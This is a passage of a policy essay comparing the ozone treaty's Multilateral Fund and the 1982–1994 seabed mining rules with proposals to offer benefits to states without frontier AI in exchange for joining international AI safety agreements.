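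The protocol's 60 members already accounted for more than 90 per cent of the world's production and consumption, so the countries outside it were doing little harm at the time. But China and India together had about 2 billion people. If each person had used 0.3 kilograms a year, the two countries would have used 600,000 tonnes, when the whole world used roughly a million. At a kilogram each, about normal in rich countries, their use would have reached 2 million tonnes, more than cancelling out everyone else's cuts.

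Their leverage was therefore likely to grow with their economies, whereas critics of deferral expect countries without frontier AI to lose leverage. But waiting also had a drawback, because members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also planned to extend the import ban to products containing CFCs, so a country that stayed outside could eventually have had trouble selling its refrigerators abroad.

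### The London bargain

Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told the London meeting that the protocol would not be meaningful without full agreement on incentives for the countries still outside. Donors then made some of their money depend on who joined. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021), the new Multilateral Fund started with $160 million for 1991–93, and donors would add $80 million if more developing countries joined. The United States paid a quarter of the protocol's office costs, and at that rate its share of the full $240 million would have been $20 million a year.

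Under UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, the fund would meet developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million to build for CFCs and $11.5 million for a substitute, the fund would pay the $1.5 million difference. This money had to be in addition to existing aid. The preamble describes the total as "predictable", which reassured donors that their contributions would not be unlimited.

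Donors and recipients shared control of the fund, with seven seats each on its executive committee. If the members couldn't reach consensus on a funding decision, UNEP's *Decision II/8* (1990) required a two-thirds vote that included a majority of each group, so neither group could set the terms or increase funding alone.

The London Amendment also made developing countries' duties depend on the money. Under Article 5, their ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promised finance and technology transfer. A country that could not meet its targets because the help had not arrived could notify the protocol's secretariat. The members had to consider the case at their next meeting and could not start non-compliance proceedings against the country before then. Donors who had failed to pay would find it hard to punish a poor country for missing its targets, although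 its duty did not lapse automatically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives non-nuclear states no similar protection if the nuclear powers neglect disarmament.

The promise of technology was looser. Members had to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair terms, but companies owned most of the technology. One developing country's delegate complained that rich governments could ban exports of harmful technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of harmless technology. The fund partly made up for this, because a country with money could buy the equipment.

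Once the terms were agreed, the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 17 countries that joined in the year or so after the London meeting.

The effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the trade bans. The original treaty contained the bans, and China and India had stayed out anyway. But the bans were only beginning to take effect in 1990, and both countries might have joined later without a fund. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules on technology.

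Both sides of the debate about deferral can use this history. Industrial countries started with a safety agreement and left most of the money for later, and the delay did little harm to developing countries' bargaining position. But the later deal succeeded because industrial countries still needed China and India to cooperate. They would have had much less reason to pay if the 1987 agreement had been enough to save the ozone layer.

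### What the fund has paid for

By June 2026 the fund had provided $4.5 billion and approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and 86 per cent of the projects were complete, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The Environmental Investigation Agency calculates that the first $3.73 billion helped end more than 283,000 tonnes of yearly consumption and about 189,000 tonnes of production of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much each chemical harms ozone. That is about $13 per kilogram of yearly consumption ended.

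Membership grew from 60 in mid-1990 to 170 by September 1999, and every country now belongs. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that most members met most of their targets well ahead of schedule.

Companies deserve some of the credit for the ozone treaty's success. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) rejects the common belief that good substitutes for CFCs were ready in 1987. The American manufacturer DuPont had stopped looking for them around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when it expected regulation. Some substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so they were worth making only if the rules guaranteed customers. American companies also expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. Much of the fund's money then went to companies in rich countries for equipment, chemicals and advice, which gave the donors' industries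 a reason to support the fund.

DeSombre worried that large developing countries might refuse to finish the phase-out, because the treaty had attracted them with payments and they could always ask for more. They phased out CFCs for nearly all uses by 2010, though scientists later traced much of a new rise in emissions of one CFC to eastern China. The longer deadline for developing countries also helped smugglers, since factories there could legally make chemicals that buyers in rich countries could no longer get. At some American ports in the 1990s, these chemicals were the most valuable illegal trade after narcotics.

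Developing countries have not always been satisfied either. When rich countries wanted to add HFCs to the protocol, because these substitutes spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, a commentary in The Hindu complained that the United States was offering India "exactly the same carrot" as two decades earlier. The protocol's members still added HFCs in 2016, and the Multilateral Fund now pays for reducing them. The fund approved $138 million for projects in 101 countries in 2025, according to its review of that year.

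Members renegotiate the fund's budget every three years. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* puts the largest budget, agreed in 2023, at just under $1 billion. Members were due to negotiate the 2027–29 budget in November 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*). Donors can use each round to cut the money, but developing countries can also use it to ask for more while they still have chemicals to phase out.

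### Sharing the seabed before anyone could mine it

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with nodules, potato-sized lumps containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, may hold more cobalt and manganese than all known deposits on land, according to S&P Global (2025). In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction was the common heritage of mankind, and in 1982 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned that principle into detailed rules.

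No country could claim the minerals for itself. An International Seabed Authority would license miners, collect payments from them and share the money, with particular regard for developing countries. It would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Each private applicant would have to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

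The payments might have disappointed many of the countries that hoped to get part of their income from them. Under one option in the Convention, a miner would owe 5 per cent of the value of its metals in the first ten years and 12 per cent after that. A mine with sales of $1 billion a year would eventually pay $120 million a year, which is less than the amount the ozone fund approved in 2025. Divided equally among everyone alive today, that is about one and a half cents each.

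President Reagan refused to sign in 1982 because of the mining rules. They would have required American companies to supply technology to the Enterprise, a competitor that American taxpayers would have helped to finance. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's council, and other members could eventually have changed the system without its consent. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign, while several other industrial states signed but did not ratify.

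They could refuse because they could license mining themselves. The United States had passed a law for this in 1980 and issued four exploration licences in 1984, according to CSIS's *Between Rocks and a Hard Place*. The law was part of what the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2025) describes as a "reciprocating states" regime, in which countries with mining companies would recognise each other's licences. Developing countries held a majority at the UN but had no ships that could reach the nodules.

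By late 1993 enough states had ratified the Convention for it to take effect a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. They had a mining company on paper but lacked the money and technology to run it. After almost four years of talks, governments rewrote the rules in the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). The General Assembly adopted it by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

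| Issue | Rules of 1982 | Rules since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must supply it on fair terms if the Enterprise can't buy it elsewhere | Buyers look for it on the open market or through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | It starts through joint ventures, and members need not finance a mine |
| Output | A ceiling protects mines on land | No ceiling |
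| Payments | Rates fixed in the Convention | The Authority sets rates similar to those for mining on land |
| Later changes | Three-quarters of members can change the system for everyone after a review | This power no longer applies |

Ecolex, an environmental law database, summarises the new provisions on the Enterprise and on reviews. Section 5 of the United Nations text leaves developing countries to seek technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". The common heritage principle, the reserved areas and the general duty to share income survived.

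Developing countries gave up most of the specific promises so that industrial states would join. Germany, Japan, Britain and France joined within a few years. The United States, which had driven many of the changes, signed the 1994 agreement but stayed out because the Senate never approved it. Developing countries have lost little from the concessions so far, because there was no mining income to lose.

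### The American licences of 2025 and 2026

No company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so the Authority has no mining income to share. Developing countries have received smaller benefits, such as training places that exploration companies pay for. They have also sponsored companies to explore some of the reserved areas, but have not always controlled the exploration. Nauru sponsors NORI and Tonga sponsors TOML, but The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, owns both.

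By July 2026, the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts (Center for Biological Diversity, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026), but it has never finished its rules for commercial mining. More than 40 governments now want a moratorium because they fear mining will harm life on the ocean floor. The Authority's council delayed the rules again at its July meeting (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*).

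President Trump offered companies another route in April 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to speed up licences under the 1980 law, including for international waters. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. By October 2026 companies had claimed or applied for areas of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone totalling about half the size of the area the Authority had designated there, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Some overlap with areas reserved for developing countries.

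The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, has certified one from The Metals Company for exploration. Conservation groups sued over this in September, arguing that NOAA had kept the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

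The administration is also leasing seabed in American waters, where the Convention's sharing rules for the international seabed do not apply. A company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026)). The low price suggests that investors still consider the business very speculative. In late November a federal court halted Pacific mining plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life (Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US Law* (2026)). The court relied on the American Endangered Species Act, so its ruling does not show that the international sharing rules can restrain the United States.

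This is an imperfect test of whether early rules bind once mining becomes feasible, because the United States never joined the Convention and so has not broken a promise to share. Many governments nonetheless think the ban on claiming the international seabed applies to everyone. Members of the Convention must not recognise mining rights obtained outside it, and a miner may need ships, smelters and customers from member countries. If those countries refused to handle the metal, the early rules would still have some force.

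The Authority has had trouble even with its own contractors. A company can hold rights from the Authority through one subsidiary while another applies to Washington. The Authority opened an inquiry into whether companies were using national laws to bypass it (Mondaq's *Deep sea mining in 2026*). NORI and TOML have brought the first contentious case against it in the international tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, which has already issued interim orders (EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026)).

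### Why the ozone money was easier to secure

China and India could have ruined the ozone layer for everyone, while most developing countries could do nothing to the seabed nodules. *A Global Politics Perspective on Deep-Sea Mining* classifies such resources as economists usually do, by whether people can exclude others from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for the next. Nobody can exclude a country from the ozone layer's protection, so donors could not protect themselves without protecting China and India too. A nodule belongs in practice to whoever brings it up. If Bolivia refuses to cooperate, an American company still has just as many nodules available to collect.

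Developing countries can still make seabed mining riskier for investors by disputing who owns the metals. *The race to mine the seabed* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, warns investors about legal uncertainty between the American and international systems. Lockheed Martin, which still holds two of the 1984 licences, has shown little interest in using them. But the rush of applications since 2025 suggests that legal uncertainty deters fewer companies when a powerful government supports them.

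Pollution from mining is a better source of leverage because sediment can drift into areas licensed to other countries. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law requires even countries outside the Convention to assess such harm in advance and prevent it. If that is right, the United States could reject the Convention's sharing rules and still owe other countries these safety duties. This gives some support to keeping safety agreements separate from distribution, although a legal duty is of limited use if nobody can enforce it.

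The ozone fund's donors also knew roughly how much they would have to pay. Engineers could estimate the cost of converting a factory, and the first budget was at most $80 million a year for all donors together. With the seabed, governments were dividing wealth of unknown size, and each could imagine that it was giving away too much. But the industrial states objected to the terms on control at least as much as to the terms on money. A smaller royalty would not have satisfied Reagan if other countries could still have changed the rules without American consent.

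The timing of payments made the ozone bargain easier to keep. Suppose a country can phase out a chemical in ten steps that cost it 10 each, and each step is worth 30 to the donors. If the donors promise to pay 100 at the end, they can default after receiving everything they wanted. If they pay 10 before each step, they can save 10 only by giving up a step worth 30 to them. The country could still take a payment and do nothing, but it would gain only that one payment before the donors stopped, and it might face trade restrictions.

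That arrangement is weakest at the last step, when the country has no further payments to lose. Members of the ozone treaty postponed this problem each time they added new chemicals, and some phase-out schedules run into the 2040s. Seabed miners, like companies that sign the Windfall Clause, would owe the most after they had succeeded. By then they would have the metal, the technology and perhaps a government willing to protect them.

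The two treaties differ in too many ways to show which of these features mattered most. One major donor insisted in 1990 that the ozone fund should not become a precedent, and the London Amendment says the fund does not prejudge arrangements on other environmental issues. Still, an AI agreement could copy the fund's method of payment for some of its terms. Governments could estimate what it costs a country to keep a data centre under inspection or to close it, and pay the country for each year it did so. They could not price a share of all future AI profits in the same way. A country that accepted such a share in return for restraint today would be relying on a promise much like the 1982 promise about the seabed.

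## Offers to states without frontier AI in proposed AI agreements

The ozone fund paid China and India because their growth could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. Few states without frontier AI could do as much damage to an AI safety agreement, and their bargaining power varies widely. The Netherlands makes chipmaking machines that no other country can make, while Bolivia has little to bargain with beyond some minerals and a vote at the United Nations.

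### What these states can withhold

The durations in this table are rough judgements.

| What a state can withhold | Who has it | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and the machines and materials they need | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | Years, until others learn to make the same things |
| Sites and electricity for data centres | Many states | Until the company picks a site, then for the months it would need to build elsewhere |
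| Minerals | A few large producers | Until buyers have stockpiles or new mines |
| Customers | The European Union and other large markets | As long as AI companies need foreign sales |
| Diplomatic support | Most states | As long as the United States and China compete for it |
| Votes and legitimacy | Every UN member | As long as the great powers want wide approval |
| A refuge for developers who evade a ban | Any state that can get chips and power | From the day of the ban, perhaps growing each year |

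States that supply the chip industry have the strongest bargaining position. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only one that can build the lithography machines they require. But Taiwan depends on American protection, so it can hardly threaten to cut off American companies. These states have mostly used their position to help the United States. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that the United States needed the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for its chip controls on China. China is trying to build a chip industry that does not depend on any of them.

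A country that hosts a data centre has less leverage than the centre's size suggests. Finke reports that the quickest any frontier data centre has been built is about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take twelve. A host that switched one off would hurt its owner badly for a while, but the owner could move within a year or so and would never come back.

Poorer countries also supply minerals, land, water and cheap labour for training AI models. Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) objects that these countries lack the power to shape or benefit from AI. The objection is fair, but in Mohseni's model competing suppliers get little in return.

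Other states' diplomatic support is worth more than it used to be because the United States and China both want partners. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. China's Global AI Governance Initiative promises shared benefits, and the United States pledged $100 million in 2024 to expand access to AI in developing countries. A government can invite the two to outbid each other. A safety agreement between Washington and Beijing might weaken that competition, so a state that relies on the competition has good reason to ask for benefits before the agreement is signed.

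The ability to host evaders could become more valuable with time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. It also cites evidence that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, which many more countries could afford.

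However, a government that sheltered such a project would endanger its own people as well as everyone else. MIRI's draft agreement calls for export controls and sanctions in response, and for disrupting the project if those fail. A small state that asked for payment in return for not sheltering one might therefore be threatened instead.

### What the proposals offer

O'Keefe, who also worked on the Windfall Clause, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home. Those that gained most from frontier AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would keep advanced chips and large amounts of cloud computing away from states that refused to join or broke the rules.

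He suggests a menu from which each country could choose:

- subsidised access to frontier models
- help with adapting models to local needs
- reserved computing capacity for running them
- training and other support for a domestic industry
- cash

O'Keefe wants the recipients to help design the whole package from the start, because some in the Global South think the benefits of the nuclear bargain fell short. He doesn't say how much each recipient would get. States that control parts of the chip supply chain might get something closer to power-sharing, since he expects them to want procedures that restrain the more powerful members.

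*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a harsher version, in which states without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips. This gives governments a strong reason to comply, but it is odd to call it a benefit. If Kenya can already buy chips, complying just lets it continue to do so. Kenya gains only if the agreement makes the world safer or adds something new, such as a lower price.

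Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits into three groups. Sharing *resources*, such as computing power, data and technical training, helps a country build its own AI industry. Sharing *access* lets people use systems that someone else controls. Sharing *proceeds* gives countries money to spend on whatever they need most, but leaves them as dependent on foreign technology as before. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of that work by Clare, Manning and Dennis, gives examples including lower prices in poorer countries, a shared pool of computing modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a fund that would hold shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

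Markets might give states without frontier AI access to the technology even without an agreement. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models has fallen quickly. These trends weaken the case for subsidising today's chatbots, but they don't give countries a share of the profits. A safety agreement might also restrict the release of open models, the only kind that nobody can withdraw after release.

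The most centralised plan, set out in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would give a single secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and share the benefits equitably. Hausenloy et al. expect the first benefits to be scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to copy for another member. Later systems might automate much of the economy. Members would then have to divide the profits, but the plan gives no formula for doing so.

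States could share in the benefits without sharing control. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wider participation makes secrets harder to keep, and suggest that many states could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. They argue that states would still join for the economic benefits and the added safety. But the consortium would have a decisive strategic advantage by design. A member excluded from the advanced research would depend on the people running the facility to keep sharing the benefits, and would have no rival laboratory to turn to if they stopped.

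*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a less drastic treaty. Developers could train models above a threshold only under strict oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause work that looked too dangerous. The paper leaves global inequality outside its scope, so it discusses benefits mainly as incentives to sign. It also cites a study finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. That finding supports a club whose members restrict trade in AI products with states that haven't met its standards.

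One suggestion for helping poorer countries more directly is for regional safety institutes to support states that lack the experts to audit AI models themselves. This would cost far less than giving those states a share of AI profits, and would give them some ability to check what the leading countries tell them.

### What MIRI's draft says about benefits

The MIRI draft concentrates on stopping dangerous AI development, but its preamble, modelled on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also seeks to preserve access to AI's benefits. The draft says that security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage countries to join, with economic sanctions if those incentives weren't enough. It would allow only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

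The plan gives other countries little say. The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, would each have a veto and pay the regular budget. Training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, would be illegal with few exceptions. Any run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, so a Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a mid-sized Portuguese-language model would need permission from both. Taiwan, whose factories the plan depends on, would declare itself bound without becoming a party, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

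Still, distribution may matter less while such a halt lasts, because nobody would be profiting from superintelligence. The drafters add that world leaders might refuse to lift the restrictions until they had dealt with problems such as mass unemployment and concentrated power. Settling distribution would then be a condition for ending the agreement rather than starting it, so it would not delay the halt. However, the Executive Council would decide when to raise the limits, so countries outside it would have to trust the United States and China to wait.

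### Paying a rival in knowledge

None of these plans explains why the leaders would keep sharing once they no longer needed anyone's cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) offers a partial answer with a model of two countries in a technology race. Research succeeds at unpredictable times, and new technologies bring benefits but may cause accidents that harm both countries. The first country to reach a major milestone gets a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In each period, the leader can share some of its discoveries, and the laggard can agree to stay out of the dangerous line of research.

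When the prize is large and ordinary AI advances are valuable too, such a pact works only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. Suppose, as an invented example, that winning is worth 100. The laggard would win half the time if it were level with the leader, and each year it is behind lowers that chance by ten percentage points. Its research also earns it a net 5 from everyday uses, so it keeps going even when it has little hope of winning. The leader can offer technology worth 35 to the laggard, but would lose 10 by sharing it.

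| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning | Racing is worth, to the laggard | Leader's gain if the laggard stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 45 | 40 | Laggard prefers to race |
| 3 years | 20% | 25 | 20 | Both accept the pact |
| 4.5 years | 5% | 10 | 5 | Leader refuses to share |

With these numbers, the pact is possible when the gap is between two and four years. If everyday uses were worth much less, a laggard far enough behind might give up without a deal.

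Paying a laggard to stop racing would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. The leader would keep advancing while the laggard stood still, and once the gap passed four years, the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would refuse the deal at the start. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge moves the laggard forward along with the leader, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. The ozone fund could rely on money because its donors still needed each further cut in chemicals.

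Stafford and Trager find that the pact can survive even when neither side can fully monitor the other. They reason that a leader can usually hide a discovery only by not turning it into products, which means giving up the benefits of those products. Their main historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where they think civilian nuclear help was an important factor in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. But Ukraine also received security assurances, so civilian help alone was probably not enough to persuade it.

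The model has little bearing on most countries without frontier AI. Kenya and Bolivia are so far behind that no leading country needs to offer them anything in exchange for restraint. China may be too close to the United States to accept an offer, since Finke puts the American lead at around seven months, and a rival that close may prefer to keep racing. The best candidates for an offer are probably countries in between. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies are trying to reach the frontier.

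### Objections to sharing

Sharing AI technology can spread the dangers the agreement is meant to contain. O'Keefe worries that a state might accept chips or a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and then leave the agreement and keep them. Dennis and colleagues add that help could narrow a country's gap with the leading countries and tempt it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The usual reply is to share safer things, such as money, medical discoveries, defences against cyberattacks, or supervised use of a model on the owner's servers.

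But most of these offers are also easy to withdraw. A company can end a country's access to a model within hours, although the country can keep any chips it owns. In early 2025, the US government had a rule ready that would sort countries into three groups for access to advanced chips. In May, the Carnegie Endowment reported that the next administration was already planning to replace the rule before it took effect. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received them.

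Chips with built-in limits might be a reasonable compromise. The recipient would keep the hardware at home, but the chips would be designed not to work in a large training run. O'Keefe calls this speculative, and nobody yet knows whether such limits would withstand a determined government. Until that is known, a cautious recipient should ask for its duties to lapse if the benefits stop, and should prefer benefits that last, such as trained engineers and a working electricity grid.

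Another objection is that every additional demand gives someone a reason to say no. If each of 10 governments independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a text, all 10 would accept it about 60 per cent of the time. With 30 governments, the chance would fall to 21 per cent. This is a good argument against making everyone agree on one distribution before anything starts, but a weaker one against O'Keefe's menu, because a core group could begin and each newcomer could negotiate its own terms. However, latecomers could no longer block the agreement, so they would get only what the core group thought their membership was worth.

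People who expect superintelligence soon also object that any delay in reaching a safety agreement could be fatal. MIRI's drafters argue that waiting lets chips spread and makes them harder to track. However, some benefits can be provided without a treaty. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors immediately fund basic digital infrastructure and applications for development, which carry little risk. Funding these early would not delay a safety agreement, and it might make later promises more believable. It would also leave the leading states with less to offer in exchange for restraint, though they would still have much to offer.

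### The UN and British initiatives of 2026

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (杨, 2026), Secretary-General António Guterres set safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as its four priorities. He also called for greater access for the billions of people AI has not yet reached, and said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially for children (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026).

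The Dialogue is for discussion, not treaty negotiation, so no country could hold up a safety agreement there. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the meeting that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports that he recommended open-source models and praised China's training programmes. His point about auditing is a good one whatever Beijing's motives, because a government that can't test a model has to take someone else's word that it is safe. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

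Three days before the meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two civil-society networks, published five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism", the taking of labour and resources from poorer countries
- "common but differentiated responsibilities", the climate-treaty principle that richer countries should do more
- accountability for companies
- data rules that promote global equity
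- investment in publicly owned computing power

None of the five is about catastrophic risk. The networks make a case about justice and do not offer restraint in return for benefits. Because they are not governments, they also cannot withhold a signature from an agreement.

Beijing talks about both security risks and development, while President Trump is wary of guardrails that might make America lose its lead. The summer's AI summits showed a widening divide between the two powers, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

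The UK has put more weight on the danger. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The UK will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

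Putting oversight and beneficial use in one document is a mild form of bundling, but a government could satisfy "beneficial use" without sharing anything, for example by using AI in its own hospitals. The G20 includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, which could press for a more definite commitment. Kenya would be represented only through the African Union, and Bolivia would not be represented.

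### Why there is no AI safety treaty yet

Demands from states without frontier AI do not appear to have delayed an AI safety agreement so far, since no binding treaty on catastrophic AI risks has got far enough for them to block. MIRI's drafters wrote in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. Scholefield and colleagues describe researchers who doubt that any agreement is feasible soon. Those researchers stress geopolitical and economic competition, different approaches to regulation in the United States, China and the European Union, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

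Great-power rivalry has been a bigger obstacle to agreement than poorer countries' demands. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China has impeded progress towards an international safety framework. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) reports that the two countries' AI race received little attention even when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) is more favourable and credits the meeting with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. Neither account of the meeting describes poorer countries' demands as the obstacle.

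But the rivalry is partly a dispute about distribution. At the 2024 Geneva talks, China, the second most powerful country in AI, demanded American chips. No other demand about distribution has come as close to holding up AI safety talks. Even if negotiators dropped every promise to states such as Kenya and Bolivia, they would still have to settle how many chips China could buy.
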